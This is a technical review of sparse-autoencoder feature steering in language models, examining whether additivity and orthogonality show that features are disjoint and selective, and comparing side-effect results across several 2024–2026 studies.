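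Even two identical features pass the additivity test when the response is linear. If both write along $(1, 0)$ in the linear example, steering either one by 2 changes the concepts by (2, 1), and steering both changes them by (4, 2), which is the sum. The test therefore doesn't detect that the two features occupy the same subspace. It would detect the overlap if the response were curved. For example, if concept 1 changed by the square of the total shift, each feature alone would change it by 4, and both together would change it by 16 instead of 8.

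An additive result is therefore evidence that the response is roughly linear over the range tested, not that the features occupy separate subspaces. A curved response can also be additive, as when a concept changes by $a^2 + b^2$, but linearity is the simplest explanation when many pairs pass. Steering a single feature at twice the usual strength would be a useful control, because it is equivalent to steering two identical features. If doubling the strength also doubles the effect, additivity between different features provides no information about their subspaces.

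In the conclusion of the revised version, Mueller and colleagues infer from negligible interactions that most feature pairs "operate over disjoint subspaces". The test can't support that inference. But they also warn that training features to be orthogonal may not produce independent mechanisms, and the two-entry example supports this warning.

Steering strength also affects the result, because almost any smooth response looks additive if the steering is weak enough. For small shifts, halving both strengths roughly halves the separate effects but cuts the interaction to a quarter. In the case where concept 1 changes by $a + ab$, steering both features by 2 gives a separate effect of 2 and an interaction of 4, while steering both by 0.2 gives a separate effect of 0.2 and an interaction of 0.04.

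Steering effects also have less opportunity to interact when there is less computation between the steered layer and the probe. In the study by Mueller and colleagues, the sparse shift autoencoders are both steered and probed at the last layer, so their effects are almost bound to add, and one can conclude less from their additivity scores.

Researchers sometimes describe a leak as an interaction. *ORBIT* (2026), a paper on steering several traits at once, reports a cosine of −0.45 between the vectors for "concise" and "expert" and of 0.46 between those for "casual" and "empathetic". It warns that adding such vectors can cancel or over-amplify their effects. Suppose that the response is linear and that the model reads each trait along its own vector. Steering one unit towards "casual" then raises casualness by 1 and empathy by 0.46. Steering one unit towards each of "casual" and "empathetic"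 raises both traits by 1.46, while doing the same for "concise" and "expert" raises both by only 0.55. These totals may be undesirable because the vectors are not selective, but each total is the sum of the separate effects, so the vectors are still disjoint.

A weak joint result also does not by itself demonstrate an interaction. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026), applying two steering vectors together reduced the expression of the traits by at least 15 percent under every method tested, and one trait often dominated. If each vector alone weakens the other's trait, adding their separate effects could produce the same reduction. Distinguishing the two explanations requires measuring how each vector affects both traits when used alone. However, many of the jointly steered outputs were somewhat incoherent, which hints at nonlinear behaviour.

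### Orthogonality and statistical independence

Orthogonal directions don't show that two concepts are unrelated in the data. If an activation $H$ varies from text to text, so do its projections onto two directions $w$ and $c$, given by the dot products $w \cdot H$ and $c \cdot H$. In *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, Teneggi and Sulam (2024) prove that in three or more dimensions, orthogonality of $w$ and $c$ doesn't imply statistical independence of these projections, nor does independence imply orthogonality. They study image classifiers, where this means that a concept's direction being orthogonal to a linear classifier's doesn't show that the concept is irrelevant to the classifier.

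Their example of orthogonality without independence is a vector $H$ drawn uniformly from the surface of a sphere of radius 1. Its first two entries are projections onto orthogonal axes. But the squares of the entries must add to 1, so if the first entry is 0.9, the second must lie between −0.44 and 0.44. Knowing one projection gives information about the other, even though the two are uncorrelated.

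The earlier vectors also show the converse if activations are not restricted to a sphere. Suppose every activation is a sum $z_1(1, -0.5) + z_2(-0.25, 1)$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are statistically independent amounts of two concepts. The readouts $(1, 0.25)$ and $(0.5, 1)$ return $0.875 z_1$ and $0.875 z_2$, which are independent even though the cosine between the readouts is 0.65.

Orthogonality can express a statistical property if one chooses the inner product to match the data. *Uncovering Meanings of Embeddings via Partial Orthogonality* (2023) discusses vectors that are themselves random variables. A conditional form of orthogonality then corresponds to zero partial correlation, meaning two variables are uncorrelated after accounting for the others. Zero partial correlation is still weaker than independence, because correlation captures only linear relationships, as the sphere example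 shows.

The inner product that Park and colleagues propose has a similar interpretation. For the readouts $\gamma_W$ and $\gamma_Z$ of two concepts, it is

$$\langle \gamma_W, \gamma_Z\rangle_C = \gamma_W^\top\, \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\, \gamma_Z ,$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance matrix of the token vectors over the whole vocabulary. If the steering directions are $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\gamma_W$ and $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\gamma_Z$, this inner product equals the covariance between a random token's projections onto them. A value of zero therefore means that the projections are uncorrelated when every word in the vocabulary is equally likely. As Park and colleagues point out, the concepts may still be correlated in ordinary text, where words differ in frequency and occur together.

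Near-orthogonality is also too common to be informative. In 512 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) trained simple models on artificial concepts whose dependencies they controlled. Their theory predicts orthogonal representations for unrelated concepts, but given enough dimensions, the models also learned nearly orthogonal representations for dependent concepts. A forum post, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, similarly argues that the orthogonality reported for concept vectors in language models occurs almost everywhere, including where it shouldn't.

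Even statistical independence wouldn't prevent leaks. In the two-entry example, the entries of the activation could be independent across texts, so that knowing one orthogonal feature never helped predict the other. Steering feature 1 by 2 would still change concept 2 by 1, because that effect depends on the readout, not on the distribution of the data.

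## Steering experiments that test both criteria

Mueller and colleagues steered with their features and measured the effects, because neither correlations nor angles determine what a feature will change. They tested independence by steering with a single feature and checking its effect on all the concepts. They tested disjointness by steering with two features at once and looking for an interaction between their effects.

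### How the tests work

Each concept value needs one feature to steer with. In the revised version, the researchers take the feature whose values correlate most strongly with the concept label, which is the same feature that MCC scores. In the first version they chose by gradient attribution instead. They trained a probe for the concept value on the final layer and computed how sensitive its logit $\Pi$ is to each feature. They then multiplied this sensitivity by the feature's current value:

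$$A_i = \frac{\partial \Pi}{\partial f_i}\, f_i .$$

If a feature has the value 3 and the gradient is 0.5, its attribution is 1.5. This estimates how much setting the feature to zero would lower the logit. The researchers averaged the attributions over many sentences and selected the feature with the highest average.

Correlation can select a feature that detects a concept but hardly controls it, which is why the first version did not use correlation. Attribution selects features that affect the output, but they may not be the ones that scored well on MCC, so the good correlations and the bad steering results could belong to different features. The revised version addresses both problems by using correlation in the main experiments and repeating them with attribution in an appendix.

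The independence test set each feature to five times its highest training value and used probes on the final layer to measure the effects. These probes were trained only on sentences without built-in correlations, so their training data gave no basis for learning science and positive sentiment as a single pattern.

For the additivity test, they steered with the feature for the measured concept value and an unrelated feature, separately and together, using coefficients from 0.1 to 5. They compared the sum of the two separate logit changes with the change under joint steering. They measured the agreement with $R^2$, which is 1 if the sums predict the joint changes perfectly.

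### What the researchers found

The paper shows the effect matrices from the independence test as heat maps. The diagonal cells are positive for every architecture, so steering makes the intended concept more likely. But many cells that pair unrelated concepts are also far from zero, especially in Gemma-2-2B.

This overall pattern is the same in both versions of the paper, although the numbers differ. The ranges below cover different architectures, models and training correlations.

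| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Method of choosing features | Gradient attribution | Correlation with labels |
| $R^2$ in the additivity test | 0.93 to 1.00 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| Mean concept independence | 0.21 to 0.42 | 0.23 to 0.76 |
| Mean feature selectivity | 0.25 to 0.62 | 0.25 to 0.84 |

All the mean scores are below 1, so the side effects typically add up to more than the intended effect. A selectivity of 0.25 means the target accounts for 20 percent of the measured change, and 0.84 means 46 percent. The best individual features and concepts score higher than these averages, so selective steering is possible for some concepts.

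The choice of architecture made little difference to the results in the first version. Each cell gives the mean, with the best feature or concept in brackets.

| Model and autoencoder | Selectivity, training correlation 0.1 | Selectivity, training correlation 0.9 | Independence, training correlation 0.1 | Independence, training correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, ReLU | 0.30 (0.89) | 0.30 (0.89) | 0.31 (0.48) | 0.30 (0.50) |
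| Pythia, Top-K | 0.27 (0.74) | 0.30 (0.61) | 0.29 (0.76) | 0.36 (1.00) |
| Pythia, sparse shift | 0.33 (0.85) | 0.62 (2.74) | 0.28 (0.76) | 0.42 (1.41) |
| Gemma, ReLU | 0.25 (1.16) | 0.25 (1.06) | 0.21 (0.47) | 0.23 (0.62) |
| Gemma, Top-K | 0.25 (1.21) | 0.32 (1.01) | 0.21 (0.75) | 0.33 (0.76) |
| Gemma, sparse shift | 0.30 (0.75) | 0.25 (0.98) | 0.22 (0.29) | 0.21 (0.51) |

The highest mean selectivity, 0.62, is raised substantially by one feature that scored 2.74. If the mean covers eleven features, the other ten average 0.41. Most of the remaining differences are small, and the table doesn't report how much the scores vary between training runs, so it isn't enough to rank the architectures. It also leaves out SpADE and the autoencoders trained on natural text.

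In the same version, $R^2$ was at least 0.98 in 22 of the 24 combinations of architecture, model, training correlation and target concept. The two exceptions, 0.93 and 0.94, both came from ReLU autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B with a domain value as the target.

### Predictions that failed

The researchers predicted from the high disentanglement scores that steering a feature would change only its own concept, but the low selectivity scores contradict this prediction.

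They had also expected features to interact more when the training data were highly correlated, but in the first version $R^2$ was never lower at a correlation of 0.9 than at 0.1. Their other prediction about additivity, that effects would add when correlations are low, was correct.

Correlated training data didn't make steering much less selective either. As the correlation rose from 0.1 to 0.9, seven of the twelve mean scores in the table rose, three fell and two stayed the same. The side effects were already present when science and positive sentiment were almost uncorrelated in the training data, so that correlation can't be the main cause.

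Results may differ at a correlation of 1, which the tables don't cover, but the paper includes a few sample texts, among them the "brave little girl" from Gemma-2-2B. The researchers also had Pythia-70M continue "It has been found that". Without steering, the model kept repeating "the one who is". With a positive-sentiment feature from uncorrelated training data, it wrote about "the most important part of the process" and then started repeating itself again. With the corresponding feature from perfectly correlated data, it wrote about "a high-fidelity material in the air-conditioning system", which sounds more technical than positive.

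The researchers treat these samples as a check that steering has roughly the expected effect and that perfect correlation mixes concepts. The Gemma texts support this better than the Pythia texts, which are too repetitive to judge for sentiment. But four steered texts are too few to show how often either effect occurs.

### Why the two versions differ

The revised version's appendix compares features chosen by attribution with features chosen by correlation. Because both were tested in the same study, this is the best evidence on how much the choice of features matters. With similar steering coefficients, the attribution features changed the logits much more, but their selectivity and independence were slightly lower. Joint effects remained almost exactly additive.

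Mueller and colleagues explain the lower scores by noting that attribution selects features for their large effects on a concept and doesn't penalise effects on other concepts. The scoring formula could also contribute because it uses log-probabilities, which would give stronger features lower scores even if they were no less selective on the logit scale.

The ceiling on log-probabilities could also make all the features look worse at a coefficient of 5 than they would with weaker steering. But the ceiling can't fully explain the side effects, because the heat maps also show many changes in unrelated concepts, and they use logits, which have no ceiling. Repeating the independence test at several strengths would show how much of the problem comes from pushing features so far beyond their usual values.

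### How surprising is additivity?

For the sparse shift autoencoders, additivity follows from the design. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers trained both these autoencoders and the steering probes on the final layer, where a linear probe always finds additive effects. The $R^2$ of 1.00 for every sparse shift autoencoder in the first version therefore confirms that the steering code works, but it isn't evidence about the features. The autoencoders' low selectivity is still informative, because the design doesn't force a feature to change unrelated concepts.

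The researchers didn't move the other autoencoders to the final layer because, in pilot experiments, these tended to separate and steer concepts less well when trained on the final layer.

The ReLU and Top-K autoencoders act on the middle layer, so about half of the model's layers lie between the steering and the probe. These layers are nonlinear and could have made the features interact, but they mostly didn't. This is a real finding, although the structure of the models makes it less surprising than it might seem.

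Each layer of these models adds its output to the activation instead of replacing it. A shift $u$ at the middle layer is therefore still present at the final layer, together with whatever changes it caused in the outputs of the layers between. If $g(u)$ is the sum of those changes and $w$ contains the probe's weights for a concept value, the change in the logit is

$$\Delta\ell = w\cdot u + w\cdot g(u) .$$

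The first term is always additive, and only the second can produce an interaction. Both models rescale activations to a standard size before each layer processes them, which limits how much $g(u)$ can grow. The first term tends to dominate more as the steering gets stronger.

Suppose that two features contribute 10 and 4 to the logit directly, and that each also adds 1 through the later layers. Adding their separate effects gives a predicted change of 16 for steering with both. If the later layers still add only 1 in total, the actual change is 15. The prediction is off by only about 6 percent, even though additivity has failed badly in the later layers.

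This argument assumes that the probe reads the activation before the model's final rescaling, which the paper suggests by defining the activation as the output of a layer. Very weak steering also hides interactions, so it is no better as a test. Subtracting the direct term $w\cdot u$ and checking whether the rest is additive would test the later layers more stringently.

$R^2$ can also be high despite an interaction when one effect is much larger than the other. Suppose that an unrelated feature alone changes the logit 0.4 times as much as the target feature, and that the researchers vary both strengths independently over the same range. If the unrelated feature loses 40 percent of its effect whenever the target feature is on, the squared correlation between predicted and actual changes is still 0.98. If it loses all of its effect, the squared correlation is 0.86. In such a case, values of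 0.98 to 1.00 therefore rule out a large interaction but not a moderate one.

$R^2$ is stricter if it measures the distance from exact agreement rather than a correlation. The scatter plots are reassuring because the points lie close to the line where predicted and actual changes are equal. But the first version reports $R^2$ for only two target values (one domain and positive sentiment), so interactions that affect tense or voice could have gone unnoticed.

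### Probes, four concepts and artificial sentences

The probes measure an activation, not the text the model writes, so a shift could reach the final layer and move a probe's logit without changing the next word much. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports a related problem in Gemma-2-2B, where factual concepts from five families could be decoded from a middle layer but didn't line up with the directions the model uses to score words. Steering them there had no effect on the output.

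The final layer is at least closer to the output than the middle layer. Scoring the generated text would be more direct, but *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026), which tests pairs of concepts such as political leaning and sentiment, points out that each concept then needs its own classifier and that interactions are hard to interpret when the text is less fluent. A study could use both measures and check whether they agree.

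Mueller and colleagues deliberately limited the scope of their experiments. They concede that their grammar produces a much narrower range of text than autoencoders normally train on, and that they test only four concepts, all with discrete values. They say they need texts with perfectly known labels to find out why and under what conditions steering fails. Larger benchmarks are better suited to measuring how often it fails in practice. The team chose the two models because other groups had already released autoencoders for them.

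This is a good defence of the independence result. If features leak even with only four concepts to separate and almost no correlation between them in the training data, simplicity wasn't enough to prevent leaks. The same argument is a weaker defence of the additivity result, because features that don't interact in short, similar sentences might still interact in richer text, where the later layers have more to process.

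### Side effects in other models

Several studies from 2026 test steering on larger models or more natural text. Some address the same questions as Mueller and colleagues, but none repeats their whole design.

*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) studied 300 features in each of four models (GPT-2-small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B), using publicly available autoencoders and text from Wikipedia. The steering was mild, adding only one unit of a feature's decoder direction at the last token.

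Duan used two measures, without labelled concepts. Stability is the average absolute cosine between a feature's effect on the next-word logits in each context and its mean effect across contexts, so it is 1 if the feature always pushes the logits along the same line. Collateral counts the features at a later layer that change by more than 0.05, relative to the size of the effect on the logits.

The study also tested whether these side effects are predictable. A regression used properties that someone can compute without steering, such as how close a feature's decoder direction is to others. Duan then steered with features that the regression had ranked as clean or messy, in new contexts:

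| Model | Stability, clean | Stability, messy | Collateral, clean | Collateral, messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.61 | 0.54 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

The differences in stability are statistically significant for GPT-2-small and Pythia-70M, and the differences in collateral are significant for every model except Pythia-70M. Selecting features in advance reduced collateral by about a quarter in Llama-3.1-8B but by only 4 percent in Gemma-2-2B. The properties that best predicted side effects also differed between models, so a rule learned on one model may not work on another.

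The low stability in the two larger models matters for additivity because, if a feature's effect depends heavily on the context, it may also depend on which other features someone amplifies. The near-perfect additivity that Mueller and colleagues found in Gemma-2-2B might then be partly due to their uniform sentences. The comparison is only suggestive, however, because Duan measured the logits of the whole vocabulary. A feature could raise the logits of different scientific words in different contexts while always raising a science probe's logit by the same amount.

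*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) tested a much larger model, Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, as an agent that could search the web, run code, handle files or ask the user for help. Yap trained probes on autoencoder features to recognise five behavioural traits and used the decoder to turn each probe's weights into a steering vector. The table shows the effect of each vector over 50 scenarios, in standard deviations (Cohen's $d$).

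| Steered trait | Autonomy | Deference | Tool use | Risk-taking | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | −0.94 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.37 |
| Deference | 0.52 | −0.52 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| Tool use | 0.68 | −0.68 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Risk-taking | 1.29 | −1.29 | 0.26 | 0.40 | −0.49 |
| Persistence | 1.29 | −1.29 | 0.25 | 0.47 | −0.52 |

Every vector changed some other trait at least as much as its own. The vectors for persistence and deference lowered the traits they were supposed to raise. Yap concludes that all five mainly control a single disposition to act independently or defer to the user, even though the vectors are nearly orthogonal, with a largest cosine of 0.086 between any two. Most of the vectors belong to different layers, which makes their angles hard to interpret, but the vectors for tool use and risk-taking share a layer and have a cosine of only −0.065.

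The measurements exaggerate the overlap. A scenario counts as autonomous if the model never asks the user for help, and as deferential if it does, so the first two columns are necessarily mirror images. A model that stops using tools also counts as autonomous. This probably inflates the two values of 1.29, because Yap found that the persistence and risk-taking vectors mostly suppressed activity instead of redirecting it. But the definitions don't explain all the side effects. The autonomy vector raised tool use and risk-taking about as much as autonomy, and Yap measured those two effects from other kinds of tool call.

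Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, steered five personality traits in 13 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Each steering vector was the difference between a model's average activations on statements that express a trait and on statements that express its opposite. They increased the steering strength in steps and scored the models' answers to open questions, such as what the model would do if it saw children throwing rocks at a dog.

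The target trait usually changed in proportion to the steering strength. A straight line explained at least 85 percent of the variance in 89 percent of the 130 cases. We would expect this if the additivity that Mueller and colleagues found comes from a roughly linear response. But a linear response to one vector doesn't prove that the effects of two vectors add, and Blas and colleagues didn't test combinations.

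The other traits changed too. Blas and colleagues report a leakage score of 0.4 for Qwen3-8B and 0.7 for Gemma-3-12B. They describe the score as the average movement of the other traits per unit of movement in the target, but the formula averages correlations, which measure how consistently two traits move together, not how far. A trait that rises by 0.01 whenever the target rises by 1 could have a correlation of 1 with it. The score also leaves out traits whose response wasn't roughly linear. It shows that side effects are common across models, but not that they are 40 to 70 percent as large as the intended effects.

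Feng and colleagues do report the size of the side effect for one pair of traits. Steering with the vector for "nervous" changed "careless" 18 percent as much as it changed "nervous". That is well below the average side effect in the first version of the paper by Mueller and colleagues, but it covers one related trait, not the total over all traits.

### Combining more than two features

Tests suggest that steering vectors become harder to control as more of them are combined. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, the desired traits weakened under every method as the number of vectors increased. With four traits, most methods either had no effect on the traits or had the opposite of the intended effect. Methods that first scaled each vector to length one kept the text much more coherent.

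The need for scaling fits a problem that *ORBIT* describes. Trait vectors vary a lot in length, and the longest can dominate the sum. The dominant trait also changes from layer to layer.

As with two vectors, these failures don't necessarily contradict additivity, because side effects could weaken the desired traits even if they add exactly. But the less coherent outputs suggest that the combined push also takes the model out of its normal range, where adding the separate effects is less likely to predict the result.

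All these studies begin with separate vectors and combine them. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) instead proposes extracting a vector directly from texts that have both traits, then testing whether the two separate vectors can explain it. This could reveal a combination that adding the separate vectors would miss. Other concepts would still need to be tested, because a vector that produces both traits as intended can also change a third.

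## Possible causes of cross-concept effects and the methods aimed at each

Mueller and colleagues found side effects even when they steered a single feature and the training data was almost uncorrelated, so neither interactions between steered features nor correlations in the training data can be the main cause. Four other explanations are possible. The chosen features may detect a concept without controlling it. Later layers may turn a change in one direction into several effects. The directions of different features may overlap. Or training may produce features that mix concepts. Researchers have developed a method for each problem, but most of their tests measure how well steering changes the target, not what else it changes.

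### Features that detect a concept but don't control it

A feature has separate weights for detecting a concept and for writing its output, so the feature that best detects science may write in a direction that has little to do with science. Steering with it would then affect the science concept only weakly, and its other effects would look large in comparison.

Arad and colleagues measure the two roles with an input score and an output score. Both start from a list $\ell$ of the 20 tokens that the feature's decoder direction favours most. To get this list, the researchers apply the model's final rescaling and token scoring directly to the direction and skip all the layers in between, a technique called the logit lens. For the input score, they collect up to 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature and take the token with the highest activation in each. If $T$ is the set of these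 tokens, the score is the share of them that are also in the list:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t\in T : t\in \ell\}|}{|T|} .$$

For the output score, they give the model the neutral words "In my experience," and turn the feature up strongly. They then find the token from the list that the model ranks highest. If $r$ is its rank, $p$ its probability and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary, the score is

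$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}, \qquad P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p .$$

Any token with a noticeable probability has a tiny rank compared with the vocabulary size, so the output score is roughly the gain in probability. The feature that responds to "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005, while the feature that makes the model write about hair has scores of 0 and 0.81.

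The scores also depend on the layer. In Gemma-2 models, features in the first half of the layers tend to have high input scores, features in the last third tend to have high output scores, and those in between tend to be low on both. Mueller and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B at layer 13 of 26, where few features directly promote their concept in the output. A feature there can still control a concept through the later layers, which the logit lens skips.

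To test whether output scores predict good steering, Arad and colleagues steered with each feature on 50 prompts and counted how many of the feature's 20 tokens appeared in each short continuation. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random made no difference. But this test is partly circular, because the output score and the measure of success use the same list of tokens.

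AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, is a more independent test. It scores each text on whether it contains the requested concept, is fluent, and follows the instructions, then combines the three scores. The table shows results for an instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features, as AxBench's creators reported | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Autoencoder features, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.29 | 0.39 |
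| The same, keeping only output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Prompting instead of steering | 1.08 | 1.07 |

The paper's headline claim is that filtering the features improves the score two- to threefold over the numbers in the first row. Compared with the researchers' own rerun, the improvement was 1.9-fold at layer 20 and 1.2-fold at layer 31. Each concept in the benchmark comes with one feature, so when the filter drops a feature, it also drops that concept from the average. Some of the gain may therefore come from leaving out concepts that have no suitable feature.

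These tests measure only the intended effect, the diagonal of the effect matrix. A stronger intended effect would make a feature more selective if its side effects stayed the same. But when Mueller and colleagues used gradient attribution, which favours features that control a concept, selectivity and independence fell slightly. A gap between detecting a concept and controlling it is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the side effects.

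Attribution can even favour the less selective of two features. Suppose one feature has an attribution of 3 for science and 2 for positive sentiment, while another has 2 for science and 0.1 for positive sentiment. Attribution selects the first, although the second is far more selective. A better rule would compute the gradients for all eleven concept values and choose a feature with a large effect on its target and small effects on the rest. This seems feasible, since in the study by Guo and colleagues, gradients usually predicted the direction of an effect correctly. But gradients describe small changes, so they may be less reliable for strong steering.

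Choosing a single feature may also be the wrong approach if the autoencoder has split a concept across several. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) studies methods that combine a hundred or more features into one steering vector. These methods rank features by how differently they activate on texts with and without the desired behaviour. Replacing the lower half of the top 100 features with random choices from ranks 50 to 150 sometimes improved steering.

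Liu and colleagues' method takes high-ranking features and adds others with similar decoder directions, giving more weight to the more similar ones. It raised the steering success rate in all 24 combinations of model, task and ranking method, by 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points, with a median of about 1.2. They checked that the text remained fluent but didn't measure effects on other concepts. Adding features could make steering more selective if their side effects cancel, or less selective if they reinforce each other.

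### One direction with several effects

A feature that writes in a single direction can still have different effects in different texts, because later layers process the change together with the rest of the activation. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in Gemma-2-2B. They removed one active feature at a time after layer 12, in up to 64 contexts per feature, and recorded how the logits of all possible next tokens changed. The change at layer 12 always lies along the feature's decoder direction, so any variation in the direction of the final effect comes from later computation.

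To compare the effects, the researchers scaled each list of logit changes to length one and calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of contexts. A high average means the feature pushes the logits in a similar direction across contexts. If the average was low, they checked for other patterns, such as effects confined to a few dimensions. The table shows results for features that a selection procedure chose because they help change the country the model assigns to a city. It includes only features with at least eight usable contexts.

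| Autoencoder | Features tested | One consistent direction | Low-dimensional pattern | Diffuse or no clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 | 6,620 |
| Top-K | 1,167 | 14 | 424 | 718 |
| Matryoshka (a Top-K variant) | 1,750 | 6 | 530 | 1,211 |

At most 1.2 percent of the features had a single consistent direction. A low-dimensional pattern was more common, especially in Top-K autoencoders. Some of this variation is expected, since removing a feature for France might make "Japan" more likely in one sentence and "Spanish" more likely in another, depending on which kind of word fits.

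The effects varied even more for features that were active throughout tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. Of 239 such features, only three had effects with a consistent direction, and three had effects with a low-dimensional pattern. Removing nine of the features together still lowered a Top-K autoencoder's accuracy on one task from 100 to 18 percent. A copying feature can't have a fixed effect on the logits because the token it helps to produce depends on the prompt.

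A feature's effects on tokens can vary across texts without its effects on concepts varying. For example, a science feature could favour "enzyme" in one text and "galaxy" in another without ever changing sentiment. Hoang and colleagues also removed features at their ordinary strength, whereas Mueller and colleagues turned them up far beyond it. With stronger steering, the part of the change that reaches the final layer unaltered matters more, so effects should vary less with context. Hoang and colleagues' study therefore shows that later layers can spread a feature's effect, but not how much this contributes to the measured side effects.

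In the central study, steering with sparse shift autoencoders changed unrelated concepts even though no layers lie between the steering and the probes, so later layers can't be the only cause.

Effects can also depend on steering strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, tested features at several strengths, alone and in combination, in three chat models. One feature in Qwen3-1.7B was active when the model said that, as an AI, it has no feelings. If the feature simply controlled such disclaimers, turning it up should have produced more of them. Instead, they became rarer in both directions:

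| Steering coefficient | −1000 | −500 | 0 | 500 | 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Activations at this layer have an average length of about 1,577, so a steering coefficient of 500 is large. At that strength, the model began to write like a contemplative philosopher, but most answers also became repetitive. Only 12 of 96 passed a check for repetition and varied vocabulary, compared with 89 of 96 without steering.

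In a cleaner example from Gemma-2-2B, turning a similar feature down to −200 reduced the share of answers with a disclaimer from 97 to 61 percent, while the share written in a collective "we" voice rose from 6 to 100 percent. Nearly all the answers remained varied and free of repetition. Such clear changes may be uncommon, since a search through 50 features in Qwen found no further coherent case. But the example shows that testing at a single strength can miss a side effect. Testing with a fixed list of concepts can miss one too, because few researchers would have thought to include "we" on the list.

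The same study contains a possible exception to additivity. The researchers turned down three Qwen features with nearly orthogonal directions, related to philosophy, disclaimers and wonder. Turning down any one of them to −500 left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. When all three were turned down, the texts kept their structure, but meaningless codes replaced some of the content. A strict test found such codes in 7 of 72 texts. It found none in 360 texts produced by turning down other sets of three features, matched for the size of the combined change. Those sets damaged the text in other ways.

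This resembles synthetic lethality, but the combined change is almost twice as large as each single change. Steering with only the philosophy feature at −1000, which disturbs the activation about as much as the combined change does, produced the codes in 1 of 90 texts. That rate is much lower than 7 of 72, but the confidence intervals overlap slightly. Even a real difference wouldn't prove that the effects on the logits aren't additive, because damage to a text may appear only once the total change passes a threshold. The result shows that additivity in a probe's logit doesn't guarantee predictable text, but it doesn't contradict the additivity that Mueller and colleagues measured.

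### Choosing directions by how the model reads them

If the problem is how the model reads a direction, one solution is to choose directions by how the model reads them. The causal inner product of Park and colleagues is a way to do this at the final layer, where a concept's readout $\gamma_W$ is the direction in which the token vectors of word pairs such as "king" and "queen" differ.

The obvious way to steer is to move the activation along $\gamma_W$. This changes the score for another concept $Z$ by $\gamma_Z\cdot\gamma_W$, so any overlap between the two readouts causes a leak. Park and colleagues' inner product suggests moving along

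$$v_W = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\gamma_W$$

instead, using the covariance matrix of the token vectors. The score for $Z$ then changes by the causal inner product of the two readouts, so the leak is zero exactly when this product is zero.

The readouts $(1, 0.25)$ and $(0.5, 1)$, whose selective directions are far from orthogonal, illustrate why this works. Suppose that every token vector is a sum of the two readouts in independent amounts, each with variance 1. Then

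$$\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma) = \begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & 0.75\\ 0.75 & 1.0625\end{pmatrix}, \qquad v_1 = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0.25\end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix}1.14\\-0.57\end{pmatrix}.$$

This direction raises concept 1 by $1.14 - 0.25\times 0.57 = 1$ and concept 2 by $0.5\times 1.14 - 0.57 = 0$. It is a multiple of the selective direction $(1, -0.5)$. The inverse covariance matrix removes the part of the readout that the two concepts share.

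The method depends on the two concepts being uncorrelated across the vocabulary. If their correlation were $\rho$, steering concept 1 up by 1 would change concept 2 by $-\rho$. With a correlation of 0.5, concept 2 would therefore change by half as much as concept 1, in the opposite direction. Such a correlation could arise if scientific words tend to be more positive than other words.

Unlike the other methods, this one targets selectivity directly. Additivity doesn't require it, because the effects on token scores already add at this point. The method is exact only for those scores. At a middle layer, a direction's effect depends on the later layers, and the results of Hoang and colleagues suggest that this effect varies with context. The method also needs a readout for each concept, which is easier to find for the difference between "king" and "queen" than for the sentiment of a whole passage.

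One could use the weights of the concept probes as readouts instead. With eleven concept values and hundreds or thousands of entries in an activation, there is almost always a final-layer direction that changes one probe's logit and no other. A perfect score would then be guaranteed by construction, so it would prove little. A fair test would need to score the generated text or use new probes trained on different sentences.

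### Overlapping feature directions

A sparse autoencoder has more features than an activation has entries, so some of its directions must overlap. In *Identifying Intervenable and Interpretable Features via Orthogonality Regularization*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) tried to reduce this overlap by adding a penalty to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\lVert \hat h - h\rVert_2^2}{\lVert h\rVert_2^2} + \lambda\sum_{i<j} (d_i\cdot d_j)^2 .$$

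The sum grows with every pair of decoder directions that aren't orthogonal, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers start from an existing Top-K autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B with 65,536 features. To save computation, each training step applies the penalty to only 1,024 randomly chosen features. They then insert the autoencoder after layer 12, so later layers receive only its reconstructions. Finally, they freeze its decoder and fine-tune the language model on mathematical word problems.

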